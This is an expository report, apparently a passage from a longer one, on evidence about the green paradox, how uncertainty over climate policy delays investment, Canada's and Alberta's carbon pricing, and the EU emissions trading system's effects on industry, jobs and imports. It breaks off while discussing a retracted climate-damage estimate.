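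The evidence from coal is similar but less certain. Lemoine (2017), the published version of *Green Expectations*, finds that coal futures rose unexpectedly when the Senate effort broke down, by $1.30 per short ton in the 2013 version. This suggests that the prospect of a law had been holding prices down. Lemoine estimates that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, or about 0.2% of a year's US emissions. Apparently, companies had less reason to stockpile coal while a law seemed likely, which left more available to burn. Faster mining seems to have contributed little.

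Norman and Schlenker point out that Lemoine's study relies on a single event, which occurred in the same week that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding. They found only a weak link between coal futures and the betting odds on a climate law. They suggest that air-quality rules already limited American coal use so much that such a law would have changed little. Lemoine had avoided the odds because few people traded the contract. The median volume was 12 contracts on days with any trading.

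If the coal estimate is right, the failed bill raised emissions, because no later cuts made up for the extra coal. The 2013 version concludes that the law would have lowered total emissions if it had passed, despite the early increase.

Investors also reacted. *Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records* (Meng, 2013) compares the same odds with share prices. For example, if a company's shares fell by 0.2% more than usual when the odds rose by ten points, its value would fall by 2% if passage were certain. Meng estimates that certain passage would have lowered the value of all listed companies by a total of $150 billion. If the loss grew in proportion to the odds, share prices already reflected about $85 billion of it when the odds peaked, four years before the cap was due to start.

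Companies that used the most carbon and energy lost the most. The bill promised free permits to manufacturing sectors whose energy use was above a set threshold, and companies that expected free permits did better than those that did not. So investors seem to have responded to the bill's details as well as its prospects.

Unlisted companies have no share price, so Meng estimated their losses from their spending on lobbying. This spending shows how much a company has at stake, but not whether it expects to gain or lose. The resulting estimate of costs to all firms ranges from $70 billion to $240 billion. It excludes effects on consumers and the benefits of lower emissions.

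### The Acid Rain Program

Waxman-Markey shows how markets reacted to a possible law, but the extra emissions are estimates based on prices. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act allow a more direct test. President George H. W. Bush signed them in November of that year, creating a trading system for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The limits first applied in January 1995, to the dirtiest power plants, so coal companies had four years to sell high-sulphur coal beforehand.

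Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, used coal delivery records to test three predictions: that coal would become cheaper, that the affected plants would burn more of it, and that they would switch to dirtier coal. They tested the last two by comparing the affected plants with others in the same states that already faced federal sulphur limits.

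Only the price prediction clearly held. Coal sold on the spot market, for prompt delivery, was about 9% cheaper in 1990–1992 than in the three years before, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew. But the affected plants as a group did not burn significantly more coal than the others, and the sulphur content of the coal they bought on the spot market fell.

Long contracts explain much of why prices and emissions responded differently. Power companies bought most of their coal under contracts that lasted about ten years on average, so they gained little from a lower spot price. Plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market did burn more, by roughly 14% to 17% relative to other affected plants. Some state regulators also wanted to approve each plant's compliance plan in advance, which seems to have made companies more cautious.

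The evidence on quantities is stronger than the evidence on prices. The price comparison has no control group, so anything else that lowered coal prices nationwide in those years could explain part of the drop. The comparison also depends heavily on 1988, when coal was unusually expensive. Without that year, the drop shrinks from 14 cents per million British thermal units, a measure of heat content, to about 8 or 9 cents.

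### When lower investment outweighs faster sales

Oil producers also have to invest before they can sell. Most of the cost of a well comes at the start, and it then produces for years at little extra expense. Kellogg (2024), in *The End of Oil*, built a model of the world oil market that includes both the incentive to sell early and the incentive to drill less. In the main case, demand falls to zero over 75 years. Kellogg ran the model once with producers who foresee the whole decline and once with producers who always expect demand to stay where it is. The difference between the two runs is the effect of foresight:

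| Assumptions | Effect of foresight on total oil extracted |
|---|---|
| Main case | −4.8% |
| Wells pay off immediately | +2.3% |
| Wells pay off immediately, and all producers use a 3% discount rate | +11.0% |

According to a summary by Kellogg, foresight lowers investment by 2% at the start of the main case, before demand has changed. A large green paradox appears only if wells pay off at once and every producer uses a discount rate as low as the return on US government bonds, and neither assumption is realistic. Most producers in the model use a discount rate of 9%, so oil sold decades from now is worth little to them with or without a climate policy.

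Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates are exceptions. Kellogg gives them a 3% discount rate because they have cheap oil and easy access to capital, and in the model they speed up production. Companies with long-lived conventional fields more than offset this by cutting back.

These results are compatible with the fall in oil futures that Norman and Schlenker found. When Kellogg delayed the start of the decline in demand by five years, as a new law might, oil prices could fall at first even though producers extracted less in total. But the drop in extraction depends on demand disappearing. Norman and Schlenker note that if 15% of demand remains after 75 years, perhaps for aviation fuel and plastics, producers in this model eventually extract almost all their oil.

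For coal, the case for lower investment is stronger, because a carbon price of only $20 a tonne doubles the cost of using it. *Coal phase-out* (2018), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes simulations of world energy markets with carbon prices that reach between $25 and $300 a tonne by 2050. In the simulations, investors began to abandon coal power about ten years before the carbon price started, which cut emissions in the meantime by 5% to 20%. Oil producers sometimes pumped faster, but this effect was much smaller. Emissions rose overall only when the price started both very late, for example after 2050, and very low. The simulations assume that governments can commit years ahead to a price that is the same everywhere, and that investors believe them.

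Evidence from fossil fuel companies is mixed. *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) found that climate policies reduced investment by publicly traded oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019, with the largest effect in Europe. *Burn now or never?* (Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues) found that after the 2015 Paris Agreement, fossil fuel companies that were more exposed to climate change increased their investment, mostly in their traditional business, while less exposed companies did not.

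Neither study settles the question, since they measure exposure differently and both cover a period soon after a collapse in oil prices that disrupted investment plans across the industry. Publicly traded companies are also a poor test of the green paradox if Kellogg is right that the Gulf's state producers have the most reason to sell early.

The green paradox seems real but small. Where firms must build expensive equipment first, it seems smaller than the drop in investment. It is most likely under a weak policy with a distant start date. This is a problem for governments that want to give firms long notice, because it also gives fuel owners time to sell.

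### Waiting to see whether the policy lasts

Firms often doubt that a policy will last, and may then postpone clean investments as well as dirty ones. Suppose a low-carbon plant costs 100 and returns 150 if the policy holds, which the firm considers 60% likely, or 60 if a new government abandons it. The firm can build now or wait a year until an election settles the matter. Building now gives an expected profit of 14. If the firm waits, it will build only if the policy survives, so it has a 60% chance of earning a profit of 50 next year. At 10% interest, that profit is worth about 45 today, which makes the expected value of waiting about 27, so the firm does better to wait.

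| Choice | Profit if the policy holds (60%) | Profit if it does not (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 50 | −40 | 14 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 45 | 0 | 27 |

Building now makes money on average, but waiting is worth almost twice as much because the firm avoids the loss of 40. Governments weigh the same kind of option value when they consider delay. The plant is profitable on average once the policy has a 44% chance of lasting, but the firm won't build immediately unless it puts that chance at about 90% or more. Modest doubts about the policy can therefore delay a project that is expected to make money.

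The example makes waiting look more attractive than it often is. It assumes that the firm loses only interest during the year and that one election settles the policy for good. If the policy could change after every election, the firm learns less by waiting, although the plant is also a riskier investment. A policy reversal can strand a clean factory just as a carbon price can strand a coal plant, as happened when car makers wrote down their spending on electric models.

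*Random Carbon Tax Policy and Investment into Emission Abatement Technologies* (Colaneri, Frey and Köck, 2024) reviews two more detailed versions of this model. In both, a power company can add carbon capture to a plant, and the government will announce on a known date whether carbon pricing continues. The company does best to wait for the announcement, and ordinary swings in electricity and carbon prices hardly affect its decision.

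In Colaneri and colleagues' own model, a company can invest gradually, as with solar panels, but pays extra for building quickly. It therefore starts investing before a possible tax increase to protect itself against high bills later. Uncertainty still usually lowers investment compared with a tax path known in advance, and a tax increase achieves much less if companies don't believe it will happen. Uncertainty instead raises investment if the company puts no probabilities on the tax and prepares for the worst case, which for a polluter is a high tax. However, a company that always planned for the highest conceivable tax would be unusual.

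Measured effects are mostly in the same direction as in the simple example. Colaneri and colleagues cite a study by Berestycki and others, who built indices of climate policy uncertainty from newspaper coverage. Higher uncertainty was associated with substantially lower investment in carbon-intensive industries. Bogmans and colleagues also found that climate policy uncertainty reduced investment by oil and gas companies.

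These findings are limited evidence about clean investment, because a fall in total investment by carbon-intensive industries could include both clean and polluting projects. The fall therefore does not show whether uncertainty about climate policy raises or lowers emissions. An oil company that drills fewer wells because of the uncertainty may emit less, while a steelmaker that postpones a cleaner furnace will emit more.

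### Canada's changing price schedule

Canada has given firms good reason to doubt announced carbon prices. In 2020 the federal government announced that its carbon price would rise by C$15 a year, from C$50 a tonne in 2022 to C$170 in 2030. The system had a charge on fuel, which households paid, and a separate scheme for large industrial emitters. The price had reached C$80 by March 2025, when Mark Carney became prime minister and set the fuel charge to zero from 1 April.

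Canada kept its industrial carbon pricing scheme but not the future price it had planned. Provinces can run their own schemes if they meet federal standards, and Alberta, the centre of the oil industry, had in effect capped its price at C$95. *A carbon and crude compromise* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Torys, reports that the federal and Alberta governments had still not agreed in April 2026. In May they agreed on a new price schedule for Alberta, which the Prime Minister announced: C$115 by 2030, C$130 by 2035 and C$140 by 2040.

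A project in Alberta that cuts a million tonnes a year might once have expected up to C$170 million in 2030, but under the new schedule it would get at most C$115 million. The later increases are also small in real terms unless the governments adjust the schedule for inflation. Inflation of 2% a year would cancel the whole rise from C$115 to C$140.

Firms often face a lower price than the schedule suggests. Alberta sets an emissions benchmark for each facility. A facility that emits less than its benchmark earns credits, which it can sell to facilities that emit more. There have been too many credits, so they have traded at low prices. A company planning to cut emissions cares about what its credits will fetch, so the agreement also sets a goal of an effective price of C$130 by 2040. Alberta will tighten the benchmarks each year and enforce a minimum credit price from 2030. According to Mondaq's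 *Implementation of the Canada-Alberta MOU*, the regulation for the minimum price is expected by the end of 2026. Carney has said that the C$130 price will eventually apply in every province, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site.

A lower carbon price can encourage more investment if firms believe in it. Suppose a company had expected Alberta's price in 2030 to be either C$170 or still C$95. If it gave C$170 less than about a 27% chance, a certain C$115 is higher than the average price it had expected. But the new price is not certain either, because the governments that set it have just abandoned an earlier schedule.

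The Canadian Climate Institute's *2030 target and net zero*, published in September 2026, projects that Canada is unlikely to reach its 2030 emissions target even by 2050, partly because governments have weakened or removed climate policies since spring 2025. It also considers the Alberta agreement unlikely to fix existing problems with industrial carbon pricing. The projection includes the effects of weaker rules and new oil and gas projects, so it can't show how much investment Canada has lost because firms doubt government promises.

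*New research explores what businesses need from industrial carbon pricing* draws on 21 interviews with industrial companies, regulators, researchers and others, conducted by the Pembina Institute, a Canadian clean-energy think tank, and a partner organisation. It recommends more certainty about prices, benchmarks and enforcement, and that governments consider the price firms actually face rather than the headline price. Interviews like these help identify investors' concerns, but not how many projects investors have postponed.

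### Contracts that guarantee a carbon price

A government can also promise a future carbon price to a particular firm through a carbon contract for difference. The two sides agree on a price, say $120 a tonne, for the emissions a project will avoid. If the market price is $80, the government pays the firm the $40 difference. In a two-way contract, the firm pays back $30 a tonne if the market price rises to $150. The firm ends up with $120 a tonne in either case, so a lender can treat that income as fairly secure.

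A guarantee can change a firm's decision without covering its whole loss. In the earlier example, building now was worth 14 and waiting was worth 27. Suppose the government offers a guarantee only to firms that build now. To remove the gain from waiting, the guarantee would have to raise the return in the bad case from 60 to just over 93, which would still leave the firm with a small loss in that case. The government would pay about 33 if the policy failed and nothing if it held, for an average cost of about 13.

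Canada and Alberta plan to offer contracts for up to 75 million tonnes and share the cost equally. *Implementation of the Canada-Alberta MOU*, from the law firm Blakes, explains that each government will contribute up to C$600 million for investments made between 2030 and 2040. If the contracts covered all 75 million tonnes, the combined C$1.2 billion would cover an average gap of only C$16 a tonne. The dates may also encourage delay, since a company that could build in 2028 might wait until it qualifies for a contract.

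The most useful term makes either government liable for the full cost of the contracts if that government fails to keep its carbon pricing commitments or repeals its pricing law. A later government would then have to weigh that cost against the popularity of a lower carbon price. This makes a reversal less likely, so the contracts help firms that don't hold them as well as compensating those that do.

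The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group, objects that price guarantees and new investment incentives for carbon capture could leave taxpayers with more of the financial risk without solving the projects' weak revenues and volatile operating costs (Brezden, 2026, *New Canada-Alberta Carbon Capture Incentives Could Shift More Financial Risk to Taxpayers*). It is reasonable for the government to bear the risk of a policy reversal, because it decides whether one happens. It is harder to justify making the government bear the risk that a capture plant costs more to run than its owners predicted, because the owners are better placed to control those costs.

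## What carbon prices do to industries once in force

A factory owner facing a carbon price can pay it out of profit, pass it on to customers, change fuel or equipment, sell less, or close. Most do several of these at once, and the mix determines who bears the cost and whether global emissions fall.

### From the permit to the price of steel

Making a tonne of clinker, the burnt limestone that gives cement its strength, releases about 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the cement industry. More than half of that comes from the limestone, so switching fuels cannot prevent it. The World Steel Association puts the global average for steel made in a blast furnace at about 2.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, including some emissions from purchased electricity.

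An EU allowance for one tonne cost €80.26 on 13 July 2026, according to S&P Global's *Europe's carbon market reckoning arrives as industry sounds alarm* (2026). A Commission official told the same publication that free allowances would cover 78% of emissions on average until 2030, down from 85%. The carbon cost of each tonne of product is then:

| | Clinker | Blast-furnace steel |
|---|---|---|
| No free allowances | €64 | €185 |
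| 78% free | €14 | €41 |
| 85% free | €10 | €28 |

Individual plants can do better or worse than this, because the EU bases free allocations on the emissions of the most efficient plants.

Suppose a steelmaker earns €50 a tonne before paying for carbon. With 78% of its allowances free, it still earns €9 a tonne. With none free, it must raise its price by €135 a tonne to break even, which means passing on 73% of the carbon cost. If competition from imports limits the increase to €100, it loses €35 a tonne. Because the furnace is already paid for, the steelmaker may keep running it until it needs an expensive rebuild.

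A car containing a tonne of steel would cost €185 more if every firm passed on the full carbon cost. That is less than 1% of a €30,000 price, so buyers would hardly notice. The danger to steelmakers comes from competitors that do not pay for carbon.

Firms can pass on the carbon price even when they get their allowances for free. A firm that uses a free allowance gives up the chance to sell it for €80, so it has a reason to charge customers for the carbon. Power companies did this in the early years of the EU system. Manufacturers have less reason to, because their free allocation depends partly on how much they produce, and a firm that raises prices and loses sales may also lose allowances.

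A carbon price can also make new equipment worthwhile. Suppose a more efficient kiln costs €8 million, lasts 20 years, and each year saves 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and €300,000 of fuel. At 10% interest, those savings are worth €3.4 million if carbon costs €10 a tonne and €9.4 million if it costs €80. The firm buys the kiln once the carbon price passes about €64, and afterwards each tonne of product costs less to make than in the old kiln.

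### Factories in Britain and the EU

Britain's Climate Change Levy, which began in April 2001, added about 15% to a typical firm's energy bill. Plants in certain energy-intensive industries could get an 80% discount on the levy by agreeing to an energy or emissions target. *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) compared plants on the full and discounted rates up to 2004. A simple comparison would have been misleading because firms chose whether to apply for the discount, so the study relied on an older pollution law that determined which plants were eligible.

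Compared with the discounted rate, the full rate cut electricity use by 22.6% and energy costs as a share of output by about 18%. Jobs, revenue and plant closures did not change significantly. The 95% range for jobs is wide, from a loss of about 2% to a gain of about 20%, but it makes large job losses unlikely.

The effect on emissions is less certain. Martin and colleagues estimate a cut of between 8.4% and 22.6%. The lower figure is not statistically significant, and the upper one assumes that total emissions fell as much as electricity use did, which is generous for plants that also burn gas and coal. The levy was also small, at roughly £4 to £8 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Even so, fears about competitiveness had led the government to grant discounts that cost about £366 million a year.

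Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, studied the EU's carbon pricing system using French manufacturing records from 1996 to 2012. The system covers plants above certain capacity thresholds, so a firm with one 25-megawatt boiler pays for carbon while a similar firm with two 15-megawatt boilers at separate plants does not. The researchers matched 149 regulated firms with unregulated firms in the same sector. Compared with their matches, regulated firms cut emissions by 14% in 2005–2007 and by 16% in 2008–2012, with no detectable loss of output or jobs.

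The regulated firms invested in cleaner production. They do not appear to have moved their emissions elsewhere, since they did not import more inputs or buy more electricity in place of fuel. The matching was imperfect, because they still emitted about two and a half times as much in 2000 as the unregulated firms they were matched with. But the two groups' emissions moved closely together until trading began and then separated, so the carbon price is the most likely cause.

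*The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2022) covered more countries in less detail. It found that emissions fell by about 10% between 2005 and 2012 at regulated installations in France, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain, but that estimate comes from only 408 installations and is barely statistically significant. Among firms in 31 countries, it found no significant change in profits or jobs, while revenues rose by 15% and fixed assets by 8%.

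The rise in revenue is a doubtful sign of success. The OECD's summary of the work, *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, reports that electricity and heat companies also increased their return on assets, probably because they charged customers for allowances they had received free. Some of the extra revenue therefore came from higher prices.

Free allocation also seems to have weakened the incentive to cut emissions, although in theory it should not, because a firm can sell any allowance it does not use. Installations that received more allowances than they needed did not reduce emissions significantly, and the OECD summary suggests that halving free allocation would have raised the overall cut from 10% to around 25%. That projection is weakly supported, because governments did not allocate allowances at random, and installations with a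 surplus may differ from others in many ways.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes. At least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, by between 5% and 21%, or 4% to 15% after a correction for journals' preference for striking results. The French and four-country estimates fall within the range. The review found much less evidence on how the size of the reduction depends on the carbon price, which a government needs to know before raising the price.

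### Swedish drivers and British Columbian workers

Sweden extended value-added tax to motor fuel in 1990 and introduced a carbon tax in 1991. In *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, Andersson (2019) estimated what transport emissions would have been without these changes, using a weighted average of other rich countries whose transport emissions had followed Sweden's before 1990. Sweden's transport emissions fell almost 11% below this estimate, and the carbon tax accounted for the largest share of the difference.

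Swedish drivers responded about three times as strongly to the carbon tax as to an equal change in the fuel price. One reason, Andersson told the American Economic Association, is that taxes rarely go down again, while drivers may expect a higher pump price to fall the next week. A forecast based on ordinary price swings would therefore underestimate the effect of a lasting tax. The result is a poor guide to heavy industry, however, because manufacturers can move production abroad and, from 1993, paid only a quarter of the general rate.

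British Columbia gave industry far fewer exemptions. Its carbon tax started at C$10 a tonne in July 2008, only five months after the government announced it, and rose to C$30 by 2012. The government returned the revenue by cutting income and company taxes and making payments to poorer households.

Researchers disagree about how British Columbia's carbon tax affected jobs. *Jobs and climate policy* (Yamazaki, 2017) compared industries in the province with the same industries elsewhere in Canada and found that the tax raised employment by an average of 0.74% a year from 2007 to 2013. Chi Man Yip used a similar method and found that the tax raised the unemployment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

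*Do Carbon Taxes Kill Jobs?* (Azevedo, Wolff and Yamazaki, 2023) shows why simple comparisons between British Columbia and the rest of Canada are unreliable. In many industries, employment in the province was already changing differently before the tax, which took effect just ahead of a global recession. Using firm-level records and a synthetic comparison for each industry, the paper estimates that the tax reduced total employment by 0.86%, with a range from a 2.42% fall to a 1.12% rise. This result is consistent with no effect and rules out a large gain or loss in total employment.

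Employment in some industries changed much more than the total. Metal manufacturers lost about 5,700 jobs, or 15.3%, and large metal firms lost 18.6%. Employment rose by more than 25% at small food and clothing manufacturers, and by 23.9% at small health and social care businesses. Azevedo and colleagues suggest that poorer households spent their tax cuts and transfers at these small businesses, though they did not test this.

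The direction of these shifts is plausible, but the gains look too large. The tax raised about C$1.2 billion a year, roughly half a per cent of the provincial economy, and returning that money can hardly have expanded small clinics by a quarter. Some of the losses also look too large. Yamazaki's earlier research note, *It's Not a Job Killing Policy*, attributed a 33% fall in basic chemical jobs to a tax of only C$10. A separate study of manufacturing plants, *How Do Carbon Taxes Affect Emissions?*, finds that the tax reduced emissions by 4% and that production rose because lower company taxes encouraged investment.

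### Why economy-wide studies disagree

Europe's carbon taxes have had no effect comparable to the losses President Trump forecast in 2017, when he said that staying in the Paris Agreement would cost the United States nearly $3 trillion in output and 6.5 million industrial jobs. Metcalf and Stock (2023), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Europe's Carbon Taxes*, analysed about 30 years of data and found effects on output and employment between zero and slightly positive. A tax of $40 a tonne on 30% of a country's emissions lowered its total emissions by 4% to 6%.

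*The Unequal Economic Consequences of Carbon Pricing* (Känzig 2023) reaches a more negative result for the EU's emissions trading system. It examines how allowance prices moved when regulators announced news about the system, then tracks the economy over the following months and years. News that tightened the system raised energy prices, reduced emissions and encouraged clean innovation, but output fell. According to Känzig's *Climate policy and economic inequality* (VoxEU), unemployment rose and wages dropped, and poorer households cut their spending significantly and for a long time, while richer ones were much less affected.

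The two studies measure different policies. Känzig and Konradt (2023), in *Climate Policy and the Economy*, compared them directly, confirmed that the trading system cost more than national taxes, and found that four differences all mattered:

- **Use of the revenue.** A government that spends carbon tax revenue on cutting other taxes returns much of the money. Free allowances raise no revenue to return.
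- **Coverage and pass-through.** The trading system includes power stations, so its price reaches everyone who uses electricity. National taxes fall mainly on heating and motor fuels.
- **Spillovers.** A tax in one country leaves its trading partners' demand intact, while the trading system affects all its members at once.
- **Interest rates.** The European Central Bank may raise rates when energy prices push up inflation across the euro area, but not because one small member taxes petrol.

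Känzig and Konradt report that the harm also varied by region, depending on the share of free permits and how few companies dominated the local power sector.

Every country that Metcalf and Stock studied also belonged to the EU trading system, which already covered most heavy industry. Their results are therefore reassuring about taxing petrol and heating, but provide little evidence about carbon prices on steelworks. Känzig's results are limited in a different way because they come from unexpected price changes, and a firm that learns of a price rise ten years ahead can prepare for it.

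They also help explain why the studies of individual factories found no harm. Those studies compare regulated firms with unregulated ones in the same economy. If the carbon price raises electricity prices for both groups and leaves their customers poorer, both lose, and comparing them does not reveal the loss. Colmer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure such shared effects.

Carbon pricing could cost households much more than the increase in their energy bills. Bigio, Känzig and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon Pricing and Inequality*, estimate that when unexpected carbon policy raises energy prices by 1%, the average household loses the equivalent of 1.5% of a year's consumption. Higher bills alone would cost a household that spends a tenth of its budget on energy only 0.1% of a year's consumption for each year the increase lasted. Most of the loss comes through lower earnings,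 and it falls hardest on young, poor and less educated people, especially in southern and eastern Europe. A rebate based on energy bills would therefore leave most of the loss uncompensated. The estimate is surprisingly high for such a small price change, though, and it depends on separating the effects of carbon policy news from everything else that affected European economies at the time.

### From €10 to €80

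Most of the evidence on EU factories comes from a period when an allowance cost around €10 and firms received most of theirs free. A manufacturer that receives 78% of its allowances free now pays an average of about €18 for each tonne it emits, which is more than the full price of an allowance during the years the OECD summary covers. The summary warns that much higher prices could affect firms differently.

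The harm to industry need not rise in proportion to the carbon price. In the model that Colmer and colleagues use to explain their results, a low carbon price only raises costs, so firms produce less. A higher price leads them to buy equipment that also saves energy, as with the kiln above, and output can recover. But firms probably make these energy-saving investments first, and later ones can raise running costs. Capturing carbon dioxide from a cement works, for example, uses extra energy for as long as the plant operates.

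The results on emissions therefore probably carry over to higher prices better than the results on jobs and profits, since a price of €80 should cut emissions at least as much as a price of €10. But the finding that industry suffered no harm comes from a time when prices were low and firms received free allowances. The losses among British Columbia's metal manufacturers suggest that exposed firms can be harmed without that protection, though the exact figure is doubtful.

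### Relocation and the border charge

When a carbon price drives production abroad, emissions move with it, which economists call carbon leakage. If an EU steelworks that emits 2.3 tonnes per tonne of steel closes and a foreign one that emits 2.8 tonnes supplies its customers instead, EU emissions fall by 2.3 tonnes for each tonne of steel, and world emissions rise by 0.5.

Colmer and colleagues found no sign of firms moving production out of France before 2013, but firms then had little reason to leave. Their data also cover only firms already operating in France, so a company that keeps its French plant and builds its next one in Turkey would not show up as a loss for many years.

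The EU's answer is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which since January 2026 has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers get a deduction to match the free allowances that EU producers receive. At 78% free allocation, an EU steelmaker pays €41 per tonne of steel, and an importer whose steel caused the same emissions would pay the same. If the imported steel caused 2.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, the charge would be about €81. Without free allowances, the EU steelmaker would pay €185 and the importer of the higher-emission steel €225.

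In principle the charge lets the EU withdraw free allowances without giving foreign producers an advantage, but it has three gaps. EU exporters still pay for carbon when they compete abroad with firms that do not. The charge applies mostly to basic materials, so a manufacturer can avoid it by building a machine outside the EU from uncharged steel and then importing it. And a foreign steel company with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing its emissions.

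Nobody yet knows how large these gaps are in practice. Importers do not start buying certificates for 2026 goods until February 2027, and free allocation has barely begun to fall, so 2026 trade figures will show little about how the full charge works.

### Industry's case in 2026

Manufacturers argue that carbon costs, on top of expensive energy, are driving production out of Europe. Allowances reached almost €93 in January 2026, then fell nearly €30 by March as leaders of large EU economies complained about the effect of climate rules on competitiveness, according to S&P Global. For a steelmaker without free allowances, that fall would cut the carbon cost of each tonne of steel by nearly €70.

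The European Commission's July proposals would give industry much of what it wanted and would also slow the decline of the cap. Clifford Chance's *EU ETS Phase V* (2026) says that free allowances for industries covered by the border charge would end in 2038 instead of 2034. A separate measure would give industry another €6 billion of free allowances between 2026 and 2030, or about 75 million at July's price. A new Industrial Decarbonisation Bank is supposed to mobilise €100 billion for clean technology, and the Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026) presents this plan as a way to make such investments less risky.

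In return, from 2031 firms would have to invest the full value of their free allowances in cutting emissions. They would receive 80% of the allowances each year and the other 20% only after independent checks at the end of a five-year plan. At today's average coverage, a steelworks producing a million tonnes a year receives free allowances worth about €144 million, of which €29 million would depend on the checks. Cefic, the European chemical industry association, rejects any such condition.

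Adrien Assous, who runs the climate group Sandbag, considers free allowances the biggest obstacle to cleaner industry. He told S&P Global that a steelmaker keeps receiving them while it uses a blast furnace and loses them if it switches to another process. He also argues that the border charge lets EU producers recover their carbon costs through higher prices, because importers pay as well.

Assous is probably right about sales within the EU of products that the charge covers, but his argument does not apply to exporters, or to a carmaker that buys the more expensive steel and competes with imported cars. His claim that the emissions intensity of industrial processes has not changed in 20 years is too strong, since French firms cut their emissions per euro of value added. The claim is more accurate for blast furnaces, where small improvements cannot replace a change of process.

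Industry's case is strongest for the 2030s. At present, free allowances cover most of the carbon cost for the average plant, and some producers have more allowances than they need. Gompertz, Cowley and Gallagher (2026), in *EU ETS free allowances*, describe a surplus large enough that producers were considering whether to sell, hold or surrender it. A firm with a surplus gains when the carbon price rises. Carbon cost figures that omit free allowances, or count them as a cost, overstate the present burden.

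Member states remain split over the carbon market. Five pressed for lower carbon costs in September (Euronews, *Five EU states push Brussels to ease carbon costs for industry*, 2026), and eight jointly defended the market against calls for delay in November (Euronews, *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market*, 2026). On 2 December the European Court of Justice gave national authorities more say over which installations must meet conditions to receive free allowances (Euronews, *EU court limits Brussels' authority over industrial carbon allowances*, 2026). Governments that want to protect their industries may therefore apply the new investment conditions more gently.

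### Forecast and actual compliance costs

Cost forecasts for environmental rules have a mixed record. Firms often warn that a new rule will be ruinous, and campaigners often reply that such forecasts always prove too high. In 2000 Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, of Resources for the Future, compared regulators' cost forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules, most of them American. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

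Much of the error, however, came from misjudging how many tonnes would be cut or how many plants would be affected. If an agency expects 1,000 plants to install a $1 million filter and only 700 do, the total cost is 30% below the forecast even though the agency got the filter's price right, and the air is dirtier than it promised. Harrington and colleagues found that US federal agencies' forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution cut were too low about as often as too high. But for rules that used taxes or tradable permits, unit costs were consistently below the forecast.

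In 2005, the White House budget office reviewed 47 federal rules, including many unrelated to the environment. Costs were more than 25% below the forecast for 16 of the rules and more than 25% above it for 12. The agencies had overestimated benefits in about two-fifths of cases and almost never underestimated them. Neither review used a random sample, since researchers can only check rules that someone later collected data on.

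Before trading began under the Acid Rain Program, forecasts of the permit price ranged from several hundred dollars a ton to $1,500, but in the late 1990s permits mostly traded between $100 and $200. The forecasts were too high for several reasons. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, improved faster than expected, and companies had a reason to look for cheaper methods because the rules let them choose their own. Railway deregulation had also made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper to deliver, and would have done so without the policy. The price briefly passed $1,500 in late 2005, after regulators set out much tighter limits, so the early forecasts overestimated prices in the first decade but not what deeper cuts could cost.

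In Britain, an inflated baseline made the efficiency targets look harder to meet than they were. The agreements that earned firms their levy discount required them to improve energy efficiency by an average of 11% between 2000 and 2010. The government expected a 4.8% improvement without the agreements, but Martin and colleagues cite a different forecast, of 9.5%. By 2002 the participating industries had reported savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon a year, against a 2010 target of 2.5 million. More than half of the savings came from a collapse in steel production that the agreements did not cause.

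Cost forecasts can be too low when engineers price the equipment but leave out lost production during installation, staff time or the cost of fixing a design that does not work at first. Agencies also have an incentive to make their rules look affordable, while firms have an incentive to exaggerate the costs.

The record gives some reason to expect that firms facing a carbon price will find cheaper ways to cut emissions than forecasters foresee, at least while they can choose among several methods. There is less reason to expect this in cement and primary steel, where the deepest cuts depend on a few expensive technologies that hardly any plants have used at full scale.

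## When the forecast fails after money has been spent

The cost of a wrong forecast depends on the size of the error and on how much money people have committed by the time they find it. The owners of a half-built reactor, for example, may recover almost nothing, even if analysts can rerun the calculation in a few weeks.

### A retracted estimate of climate damage

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published an estimate of climate damage in *Nature*. They compared weather and economic growth across regions within countries, and allowed for bad weather to reduce growth for up to ten years. They projected that by mid-century world income would be 19% lower than without climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. With high emissions, the projected loss reached 62% by 2100, about three times earlier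 estimates.

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, adopted the estimate within seven months. It put the new damage function into its fifth set of scenarios, which banks use to test how climate change might affect them (NGFS, 2024). Projected losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% of world output to 7–15%. The NGFS warned users that the range of possible losses was wide.

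Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which assesses the government's finances, then used the network's figures. Assuming almost 3°C of warming this century, it raised its estimate of the loss to the British economy by the early 2070s from 5% to 8% of national income (Evans 2025, *OBR*). The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025) projects that climate damage on that path would add 56% of national income to public debt by 2073–74, 23 percentage points more than the office had projected a year earlier. Nearly half of those 23 points came from dividing the debt by a smaller national income.

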